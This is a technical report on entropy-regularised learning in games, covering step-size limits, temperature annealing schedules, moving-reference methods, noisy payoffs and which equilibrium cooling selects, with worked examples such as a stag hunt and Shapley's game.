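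*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) proves a local convergence condition for any two-player zero-sum matrix game. In this report's notation, the condition is $s<2/(1+\|R\|^2/4\tau^2)$, where $\|R\|$ is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix. For Game Z, $\|R\|^2/4$ is 1.71, so this condition is slightly stricter than the exact one. In matching pennies the two agree. The paper's simulations of matching pennies converge when the condition holds and otherwise settle into a permanent cycle around the equilibrium.

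These calculations describe play that starts near the equilibrium. In *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) prove that essentially the same update, which they call magnetic mirror descent, converges from any starting point with full support. If $\eta\le\tau/L^2$, where $L$ is the largest payoff in absolute value, the divergence from the logit equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\tau$ per round. At the largest permitted step, reducing the divergence by a factor of $e$ takes about $L^2/\tau^2$ rounds. In Game Z, that step is between a fifth and a sixth of the local limit, but it depends on $\tau$ in the same way.

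### Responding to a forecast

The strict limit comes from responding to the opponent's current strategy, which she is about to leave. If each player could respond to the other's *next* strategy, the divergence would shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per round for any η up to 1/τ. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, approximate this with a forecast. In their predictive update, both players start from uniform strategies $x_0$ and $y_0$ and do the following each round:

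1. Compute provisional strategies from the current ones,

$$\bar x\propto x_t^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(\eta Ay_t),\qquad \bar y\propto y_t^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(-\eta A^{\top}x_t).$$

2. Go back to $x_t$ and $y_t$, and make the real update against the provisional strategies,

$$x_{t+1}\propto x_t^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(\eta A\bar y),\qquad y_{t+1}\propto y_t^{1-\eta\tau}\exp(-\eta A^{\top}\bar x).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ may be as large as $1/(\tau+2\|A\|_\infty)$, where $\|A\|_\infty$ is the largest payoff in absolute value. This limit does not shrink as $\tau$ falls, and each round still multiplies the divergence by at most $1-\eta\tau$, so dividing $\tau$ by ten requires about ten times as many rounds rather than a hundred. An optimistic version uses the previous round's provisional strategies to make the new forecast. It needs one payoff evaluation per round instead of two, but its maximum learning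 rate is about half as large.

The table gives the number of rounds needed to cut the distance to the logit equilibrium of Game Z by a factor of ten. The damped rule uses its best step, which is half the limit, and the predictive update uses its largest permitted step.

| τ | Step limit, damped rule | Rounds, damped rule | Rounds, predictive update (guaranteed) | Rounds, predictive update (linearised) |
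|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 670 | 190 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 0.00014 | 66,000 | 1,800 | 51 |

The last column hardly depends on τ because, in a game this simple, the forecast turns the outward spiral inwards even without the entropy bonus. The bonus matters more when a game has several equilibria. Cen and colleagues note that earlier proofs for optimistic updates without the bonus required a unique Nash equilibrium, and that the known rates could worsen sharply with the number of actions. With the bonus, their bound depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

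### One small temperature, chosen in advance

The easiest procedure is not to cool at all. Since the Nash gap at a logit equilibrium is at most τ ln n, a player can choose τ from the accuracy she wants and keep it fixed. For a gap of ε, summed over the two players, Cen and colleagues set

$$\tau=\frac{\varepsilon/4}{\ln m+\ln n}$$

in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The last iterate then reaches the target in about $\|A\|_\infty/\varepsilon$ rounds, up to logarithms. In Game Z with ε = 0.01, τ is 0.0018 and their bound gives about 31,000 rounds. The regret bound for average play needs about 250,000 rounds for the same accuracy, although it requires only that players see each other's actions. Cen and colleagues assume that each player observes exactly what every action would earn against the opponent's mixed strategy.

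Ma extends the method to games with $N$ players on a network. Each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from games with her neighbours, and everyone's payoffs together add up to zero. Play passes through $H$ stages, and the actions of certain players affect which state comes next. With $A$ the largest number of actions, the temperature is $\varepsilon/(2H\ln A)$, and the last iterate reaches a gap of ε in about

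$$\frac{N^2H^3\ln A}{\varepsilon}$$

rounds, again up to logarithms. All players must know the payoffs and transition probabilities and reveal their strategies every round. The fixed number of stages matters too, because finding a stationary equilibrium of the infinite version is computationally hard in general.

Ma tests six temperatures between 0.5 and 0.001 on random games with three players and five stages. Runs at lower temperatures end with smaller Nash gaps but take longer to level off, and the number of rounds needed is roughly inversely proportional to the final gap.

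The main drawback of a fixed temperature τ is that the gap stops falling once play reaches the logit equilibrium. Someone who later wants a smaller gap has to lower τ and continue.

### A temperature that falls with the step size

With stepwise cooling, the player does not need to choose ε in advance, and the number of rounds still grows like 1/ε. Cen and colleagues mention such schedules but do not analyse them. Their fixed-temperature theorem is enough to analyse a simple version in which the player halves τ at each stage, restarts from uniform strategies, and continues until the bound for that stage holds. Each stage takes about twice as long as the one before, so all the stages together take at most about twice as long as the last.

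Lowering the temperature every round is harder to analyse, because the pull towards the equilibrium weakens while the equilibrium moves. *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier methods of this kind, one by Jayash Koshal and colleagues and one by Tatiana Tatarenko and Maryam Kamgarpour. Both converge asymptotically, with no bound on the number of rounds needed.

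For the damped rule, the calculation for Game Z suggests how fast τ may fall. Smooth fictitious play has the same form, with $s$ equal to about $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. The limit on $s$ is about $1.39\tau^2$ at low temperatures, so $1/n$ stays below it if τ falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Allowing for the change in τ gives the same threshold rate. On a slower schedule, even the last iterate should approach the equilibrium of Game Z, and on a faster one it spirals outwards. With $\tau=c/\sqrt n$, $c$ must be above 1.2 for the last iterate to converge. The rock-paper-scissors run described earlier used τ = 10/t, which falls much faster than the threshold rate, and its last iterate did drift away. The calculation is only a guide, because it applies only near the equilibrium of one game.

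An explicit rate for continuous cooling does exist for a different setting. Lu and Monmarché (2025), in *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics*, study games in which each player chooses a point from a continuous space, a torus, and her loss is the sum of smooth zero-sum games against each of the others. Her mixed strategy is like a cloud of infinitely many points. Each point moves downhill on her expected loss, while random noise scaled by τ pushes it about. She responds to a discounted average of the opponents' past strategies, in which the newest has a weight of order $1/\sqrt t$. The temperature follows

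$$\tau_t=\frac{1}{\delta\ln(c_0+t)},\qquad \delta\le\frac{1}{12M_0},$$

where $M_0$ is the largest loss in absolute value and $c_0$ is a large constant. The Nash gap, summed over players, then falls at least as fast as a constant times $\ln\ln t/\ln t$.

This guarantees that annealing reaches a mixed equilibrium, but extremely slowly. With losses between −1 and 1, τ reaches 0.1 only when $c_0+t$ is about $10^{52}$. The schedule has to be logarithmic for the same reason as in simulated annealing. The points move only locally, so noise must carry them over barriers in the loss, and at a fixed temperature the proved rate of convergence falls exponentially in 1/τ. In a finite game, a logit update compares all the actions at once, so it has no such barriers to cross. The theorem also relies on the averaging. It is still unknown, even at a fixed temperature, whether the players converge when both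 update at the same speed in response to each other's current strategies.

### A fixed temperature with a moving reference

A third procedure keeps τ fixed but draws players towards a reference strategy ρ that moves, instead of towards the uniform strategy. In the version of Sokota and colleagues, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\bigl[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta u_t(a)}\bigr]^{1/(1+\eta\tau)} .$$

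Play settles at the strategy $\pi(a)\propto\rho(a)\,e^{u(a)/\tau}$, where ρ is the reference strategy, u(a) is the payoff to action a, and τ is the temperature. If ρ is a Nash equilibrium that uses every action, each player's actions all earn the same payoff and π = ρ, so the bonus causes no error at any temperature. The players can therefore let play settle, make the result the new reference, and repeat.

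In Game Z, near the equilibrium, each such move divides the distance from the Nash equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+1.44/\tau^2}$. At τ = 1 this factor is only 1.56, but the damped rule settles to within one percent in about 18 rounds. Sixteen moves, or about 300 rounds, reduce the error in the strategies from 0.1 to 0.0001. Cooling alone would have to lower τ to about 0.00125 to get as close, and the damped rule would then need over four million rounds for each tenfold reduction in its distance from the logit equilibrium.

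Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that this procedure converges in two-player zero-sum games. If $z^*$ is a Nash equilibrium and the reference moves from ρ to ρ′, then

$$D(z^*\|\rho)\ge D(z^*\|\rho')+D(\rho'\|\rho).$$

Each move thus brings the reference closer to the equilibrium by at least the size of the move. Since the initial distance is finite, the moves must shrink to zero, and a reference that no longer moves is a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that play settles fully before each move. With an entropy-based divergence, it also assumes that some equilibrium gives every action positive probability. It gives no rate of convergence. Perolat and colleagues also recover the original equilibrium, provided every action has positive probability.

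Abe and colleagues prove rates without that condition. They measure closeness to the reference by squared distance instead of divergence, so their rule is not a logit rule. It covers all games with smooth, monotone payoffs, including zero-sum matrix games. The rule pulls players' strategies towards a weighted average of the latest reference and the first, with less weight on the first each time the reference moves. After $T$ rounds, the Nash gap of the last iterate is of order $1/T$ if players observe exact payoffs and $T^{-1/7}$ if their observations have mean-zero noise with bounded variance, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their previous method achieved $T^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-1/10}$, respectively. With noise, guaranteeing a tenfold smaller gap still takes ten million times as many rounds under the improved bound.

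| Procedure | Rounds for a gap of ε, ignoring logarithms | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed small τ (Cen and colleagues) | 1/ε | Exact payoffs, ε chosen in advance |
| Fixed small τ, networked games (Ma) | N²H³/ε | Known game, finite number of stages, strategies revealed |
| Falling τ, continuous strategies (Lu and Monmarché) | Exponential in 1/ε | Pairwise zero-sum games, infinitely many points per player |
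| Moving reference (Yu and colleagues) | No rate | Exact payoffs, an equilibrium that uses every action |
| Moving reference (Abe and colleagues) | 1/ε, or 1/ε⁷ with noise | Monotone payoffs, noise with bounded variance |

### Annealing with sampled payoffs

Annealing works well in small games when payoffs are exact. Sokota and colleagues tested it on four such games, including two simplified forms of poker, by lowering the temperature and step size together. They also tested a fixed temperature with a moving reference. The last iterate approached equilibrium with both methods, which did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games. CFR+, an improved form of counterfactual regret minimisation, did best.

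Yu and colleagues repeated the annealing test with payoffs estimated from sampled games. They used Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards, and represented each player's strategy with a small neural network trained by a standard policy-gradient method. They lowered the temperature linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with four runs per setting. The Nash gap, averaged over the two players, fell steadily at first but rose again as the temperature became small, and the runs eventually diverged. When they also lowered the step size to zero, learning was slower and the runs still diverged late.

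Yu and colleagues point to the condition that the temperature must stay above a multiple of the step size. This can explain the runs with a constant step size, but it cannot fully explain the others, because when the temperature and step size both fall linearly and the step size reaches zero first, the ratio of temperature to step size never drops below its starting value. Sampling noise probably contributes. The optimiser may also contribute, since it rescales gradients by their recent size and so does not take smaller steps merely because the gradients shrink.

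The effect of noise is easy to calculate in Game Z. Suppose the players use the damped rule but respond to each other's sampled actions. The row player's payoff difference is then 3 or −2 each round, with a standard deviation of about 2.45. In the long run, the variance of each player's log-odds is approximately

$$\frac{6\eta}{2\tau-1.44\eta}.$$

With η = 0.0001, this gives the following approximate Nash gaps for the last iterate.

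| τ | Gap at the logit equilibrium | Average gap with sampled actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |

All four temperatures satisfy the step limit, but play gets worse as the temperature falls below about 0.1. For the error from noise to fall in proportion to τ, η must fall like $\tau^3$. The pull per round, ητ, then falls like $\tau^4$, so play takes about 10,000 times as many rounds to settle when the temperature is ten times lower. Annealing with noise can therefore work, but linear schedules like those in the Kuhn poker test lower the temperature much too fast at the end.

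Yu and colleagues found a similar U-shape when they compared fixed temperatures in Kuhn and Leduc poker. Their method, NashPG, keeps the temperature at 0.2 and periodically copies the current strategy into the reference. It did not diverge at that setting in any of their seven games, although the neural-network version has no convergence proof. In head-to-head play against a fixed uniform reference, it clearly won at no-limit Texas hold'em, but the differences in Liar's Dice and Battleship were within one standard deviation of zero. The Kuhn poker runs are a warning about annealing with noisy payoffs, but they cover only one small game, two starting temperatures and one shape of schedule.

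### How failure shows

When a schedule cools too far for its step size, the Nash gap of the last iterate falls and then rises. In Game Z with η = 0.1, the turning point is near τ = 0.072, below which the logit equilibrium no longer attracts play and deviations from it grow. At τ = 0.05, these deviations double about every 310 rounds until play settles into a cycle.

The rise may come well after the temperature passes this point. If payoffs are exact and cooling is smooth, play can stay close to the logit equilibrium for thousands of rounds after it has become unstable, because there is almost no deviation for the instability to amplify. Noise adds a new deviation every round, so a schedule that appears safe when calculated with exact payoffs can fail when players sample them.

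Average strategies can hide the problem, so a player should compute the gap from the current strategies. If the gap levels off, play has probably reached the logit equilibrium and a lower temperature will help. If it rises, the player can hold τ fixed and halve the step size. If the gap then falls, the steps were probably too large or too noisy for that temperature, and further cooling would make the problem worse.

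## Which equilibrium cooling selects when there are several

A game that isn't zero-sum can have several logit equilibria when the temperature is low enough, as Game P does at τ = 1. The outcome then depends on how play reached that temperature.

At infinite temperature everyone plays uniformly, and as τ falls this logit equilibrium traces a path. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game this path is connected and leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The exceptions are games with exact ties or symmetries, where the path can split. Any other logit equilibria lie on separate curves. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that each of these curves connects two Nash equilibria and turns around at some positive temperature. Play that cools from a high temperature reaches these curves only if it leaves the path.

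### A stag hunt

Two players each choose stag or hare. A player who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A player who chooses stag gets 4 if the other also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria, and both players prefer the first.

If each player chooses stag with probability $s$, stag pays $4s-3$ more than hare, so a logit equilibrium satisfies

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{(3-4s)/\tau}}.$$

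Against uniform play, stag's expected payoff is 1 lower than hare's, so $s$ drops below 1/2 as soon as the temperature is finite. It can never return to 1/2, because logit choice gives stag a probability of 1/2 only when the two actions have equal expected payoffs, and at $s=1/2$ they do not.

| τ | Probability of stag on the path | Other logit equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.472 | none |
| 2 | 0.28 | none |
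| 1 | 0.059 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.867 and 0.972 |

The path leads to (hare, hare), and cooling more slowly does not change this. The two other logit equilibria exist only below τ ≈ 0.279, on a curve that joins (stag, stag) to the mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses stag with probability 3/4.

The potential of this game is 3 at (hare, hare), 1 at (stag, stag) and 0 elsewhere. Slow log-linear learning selects the potential maximiser through random escapes, so it also ends at (hare, hare).

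### When the path and random escapes disagree

In Game P, the path leads to the potential maximiser, (A,A). Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose A. A pays the row player $12q-2$ more than B, and it pays the column player $12p-8$ more. If a logit equilibrium had $p+q=1$, these two differences would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 2. The path therefore never crosses the line $p+q=1$. It starts on the side where $p+q>1$, because the differences also add up to 2 at uniform play, and (A,A) is the only Nash equilibrium on that side. The same argument works for every two-player, two-action potential game with two strict pure equilibria and a single potential maximiser.

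The argument needs an exact potential. Rescaling one player's payoffs destroys it, as described earlier, and can change what either process selects:

| Version of Game P | End of the path | Slow log-linear learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (A,A) | (A,A) |
| Column player's payoffs divided by 4 | (A,A) | (B,B) |
| Row player's payoffs divided by 10 | (B,B) | (A,A) |

In the last version, the row player's effective temperature is ten times the column player's. She is still playing almost uniformly when the column player settles on B, the better reply to uniform play, and she moves to B later. Random escapes depend instead on the mistake with the smallest payoff loss, and the row player now loses only 0.2 by leaving (B,B).

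Turocy (2005) connects the path in two-action games with risk dominance in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*. An equilibrium is risk-dominant if the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger there than at the other pure equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the product is 9 for hare and 1 for stag, so hare is risk-dominant. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number, so (A,A) is risk-dominant in all three versions of Game P. Risk dominance therefore does not reliably predict the path when the players' payoff scales differ.

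With more than two actions, the path can miss the potential maximiser even when the potential is exact. Suppose each player's payoff is 1.2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. The path then leads to A. Now suppose B is split into two identical copies, and players still get 1 if they choose different copies. Against uniform play, the expected payoff is 0.4 from A and 0.67 from each copy of B, so the path leads to B, although (A,A) still has the highest potential. Anyone modelling a game for cooling should therefore check for near-duplicate actions.

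### A coordination game where the path splits

Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If the opponent chooses the first action with probability $q$, the first action pays $2q-1$ more than the second. Uniform play is a logit equilibrium at every temperature $\tau$. Near it, a small change in $q$ changes the player's own probability of choosing the first action by $1/(2\tau)$ times as much. When $\tau$ is above 0.5, this response is smaller than the change in $q$, and uniform play is the only logit equilibrium. When $\tau$ is below 0.5, there are two others, one in which both players favor the first action and one in which both favor the second.

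The two new equilibria move quickly away from uniform play as τ falls. The more likely action has probability 0.62 at τ = 0.49, 0.76 at τ = 0.45 and 0.95 at τ = 0.3. An exact calculation could stay at uniform play as τ falls to zero and end at the mixed equilibrium, where each player earns only 1/2. Real play would not stay there, and a rounding error or a few chance moves can decide which equilibrium the players reach. If both players lean towards the same action by 0.001 at τ = 0.4, and each makes a fresh logit choice every round, the lean grows by about 25 percent per round and reaches 0.1 after roughly 21 rounds.

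A small difference in payoffs removes the split. If matching on the first action gives a payoff of 1.02, the path moves smoothly towards that action, whose probability is already 0.67 at τ = 0.5. But errors of similar size in the players' payoff estimates can still lead them to the other equilibrium.

Harris, McCallum and Harre prove in *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* that two-player, two-action games allow only two kinds of abrupt change. One is a fold, where two logit equilibria meet and vanish, as in the stag hunt at τ = 0.279. The other is a cusp, where two folds meet, as in this coordination game at τ = 0.5.

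### Following the path

The simplest way to compute the path is to repeat three steps:

1. Start from uniform play at a very high temperature.
2. Lower τ a little and solve the logit equations again, starting from the last solution.
3. Stop when the Nash gap is small enough.

This procedure fails where the path turns back, because staying on it then requires *raising* the temperature for a while. In a coordination game with three actions, for example, suppose players get 1.01 for matching on the first action and 1 for matching on either of the others. Along the path, the probability of the first action rises from 1/3 to 0.40 as τ falls to 0.3615. The path then turns back, and τ rises to 0.370, where the probability is 0.57. After that, τ falls again and the probability approaches 1.

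Just below τ = 0.3615, no solution remains with the first action's probability near 0.40. The solver may jump to a later part of the same path, where that probability is 0.70, or to an equilibrium where the second or third action has a probability of about 0.65. A smaller temperature step would not prevent the jump.

Turocy's remedy is to measure progress by distance along the curve instead of by temperature. The method treats β as an unknown, along with the logarithms of the probabilities, so β may rise or fall during a step. At each point it calculates the direction of the curve, takes a short step that way, and uses Newton's method to return to the curve. If the correction is difficult, it tries again with a shorter step. Gambit, a free software package for game theory, implements this method and by default stops when no player can gain more than $10^{-8}$ of the payoff range.

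The method needs the full game and can take a long time to run. Bland and Turocy report that most of the time goes into computing expected payoffs, because every action has positive probability, so each calculation must cover all action profiles. Using the game's structure can greatly reduce this time. In a two-bidder auction with 50 possible valuations and 100 bids for each, their code traces the path in about 20 minutes. No known method is fast for all games, since following the path to its end means finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem believed to be computationally hard in general.

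In games with several moves, the number of complete plans can grow exponentially with the number of decision points. *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games via a Sequence-Form Variant* (Hou, 2026) avoids listing them by describing strategies through sequences of actions, whose number grows only linearly.

### Annealing in large games

*Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that approximately follows the path in games too large to store. At each temperature τ, it adjusts all strategies to reduce the players' total gain from deviating, measured in entropy-weighted payoffs. When the estimated gain falls below a threshold, it halves τ.

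They prove that a basic version with exact gradients converges to the end of the path if the path has no branches and never turns back in temperature, the equilibrium moves at a bounded rate as β rises, and gradient descent succeeds from anywhere within some fixed distance of the equilibrium. In the three-action game above, the path does turn back, and none of these four assumptions is easy to check in a large game.

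The practical version estimates payoffs from sampled play, which introduces a bias. In one example, a player's three actions have true expected payoffs of 0, −0.5 and −0.5. But against any single sampled action of the opponent, one of the two inferior actions has a payoff of 1, so an exact best response to the sample never picks the best action. Logit choice at τ = 1 picks it with probability 0.26 on average, when the correct probability is 0.45. At τ = 10 the two probabilities are 0.342 and 0.345. The bias grows as the temperature falls, so sampling is safest early in the run. Averaging over past samples reduces the bias, but what remains still rules out a convergence proof.

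The sampled method still performed well in tests. In a four-player game of dividing forces between battlefields, with 66 actions per player, Gambit's path tracer took 101 minutes to reach τ = 1, where the total gain from deviating was 0.066. The sampled method got below that gain in about three minutes. In the largest test, seven players each chose one of 21 trained programs to play the board game Diplomacy for them, which gives 1.8 billion action profiles. The estimated incentive to deviate fell below 0.03 within 100 updates, using less than 2.5 percent of the simulated games needed to estimate every payoff. Annealing also did better than the fixed temperatures tested. The Diplomacy test used Tsallis entropy, a different measure of randomness, so the method did not follow the logit path exactly. A small incentive to deviate also shows only that play is near *some* approximate equilibrium,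 not that the method stayed on the path.

### Raising the temperature and lowering it again

Suppose play in the stag hunt is at the stable logit equilibrium near (stag, stag) and the temperature τ is 0.25. Each player chooses stag with probability 0.972. If τ rises slowly, this probability falls to 0.925 at τ = 0.279, where this equilibrium vanishes. Play then moves to the equilibrium near (hare, hare), where the probability of stag is about 0.00002. Lowering the temperature again does not bring stag back, because play is now on the path that leads to hare.

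Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study such jumps in a continuous-time form of Q-learning in which each player may have her own temperature. In two-action coordination games where both players prefer the same equilibrium, if either player explores enough, play settles at the risk-dominant equilibrium once exploration stops. In their stag hunt this makes both players worse off. In another of their games the risk-dominant equilibrium is also the better one, so reheating helps players who are stuck at the worse one. They prove that for any number $M$, there is a potential game in which a period of exploration divides every player's eventual payoff by at least $M$, and another in which it multiplies every payoff by at least $M$.

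When the players prefer different equilibria, as in Game P, the timing of cooling also affects which one they reach. If both start very hot, the player who cools first gets her preferred equilibrium. When the row player cools first, she faces near-uniform play, against which A's expected payoff is 4 higher than B's. She settles on A, and the column player does the same once she cools. When the column player cools first, B's expected payoff is 2 higher for her, and play ends at (B,B). Leonardos and Piliouras find that changing only one player's exploration schedule also changes the outcome in a similar game.

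They also simulate a two-player potential game with ten actions each and random payoffs. From 100 starting points, one near each pure profile, play first settles at many different local maxima of the potential. Raising the temperature brings all the runs to nearly uniform play, and lowering it again takes them all to the same profile, which here is the potential maximiser. Raising the temperature this far makes the result independent of the starting point, but the runs can all agree on a poor equilibrium. In the stag hunt, they would all end at hare, even though both players do better when both hunt stag.

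### When cooling ends in a cycle

The path can also lead to an equilibrium that play does not approach. In Shapley's game each player has three actions. The row player earns 1 if she matches the column player, and the column player earns 1 if her action is one step ahead of the row player's, with action 1 following action 3. All other payoffs are 0. The only Nash equilibrium is uniform play, which is also a logit equilibrium at every temperature, so the path stays at uniform play as the temperature falls.

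Whether play stays there depends on τ. Near uniform play, a logit choice changes by $1/(3\tau)$ times the change in payoffs. The row player's reply copies the column player's deviation, and the column player's reply shifts the row player's deviation by one action, a third of a full turn. Each player's reply thus accounts on average for a sixth of a turn, or 60 degrees. The part of the reply that reinforces the existing deviation is

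$$\frac{1}{3\tau}\cos 60^\circ=\frac{1}{6\tau}.$$

If players adjust gradually, uniform play is stable only for τ above 1/6, and below that, deviations from it grow. Smaller steps help with the overshoot in zero-sum games but not here, because the calculation already assumes infinitely small steps.

Smooth fictitious play with β = √n passes this threshold after 36 rounds. Its regret still vanishes, but its averages move away from the equilibrium and cycle. At very low temperature, the players together earn about 1 per round in this cycle, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, because play moves almost entirely among profiles where one of them earns 1.

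Play can leave an unstable equilibrium and settle at another one instead of cycling. This happens in the two-action coordination game, where players' replies to a deviation from the uniform equilibrium push play further in the same direction.

For larger games, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, give temperatures that guarantee convergence of continuous-time Q-learning to a unique logit equilibrium. Each player plays a two-player game with each of her neighbours, and her payoffs add up. If every link has the same game, it is enough that

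$$\tau>\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\|G\|,$$

where σ measures how far the game is from zero-sum and $\|G\|$, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, measures how densely the network connects the players. For Shapley's game σ is 2. With 15 players the condition gives these temperatures:

| Network | Temperature that guarantees convergence |
|---|---|
| Ring | 2 |
| Star, with one player linked to all others | 3.7 |
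| Every pair linked | 14 |

The figure for the ring does not depend on the number of players, and simulations show the same pattern. For two players, the condition requires τ above 1, six times the exact threshold for local stability, so play may remain stable at temperatures well below 1. If every link is a zero-sum game, any positive temperature is enough in continuous time.

The large-population guarantee in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* is conservative in the same way. Lowering the temperature τ tightens its bound on the Nash gap but can violate its stability condition. In one of the paper's three-action games, that condition requires τ above 1.5, although the uniform equilibrium stays stable down to 1.

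Hussain and colleagues turn this trade-off into a stopping rule. At a logit equilibrium, a player's gain from deviating is exactly

$$\tau_i\Bigl[\max_a\ln\pi_i(a)-\sum_a\pi_i(a)\ln\pi_i(a)\Bigr].$$

A coordinator starts at a temperature that guarantees convergence, lets play settle, and then lowers the temperature of only the player with the largest gain. When play no longer settles, the coordinator stops and keeps the last equilibrium found. In 500 random games on a ring of 15 players with two actions each, this generally brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the formula gives a gain of zero at every temperature because uniform play is already the Nash equilibrium, so lowering τ can only make play less stable.
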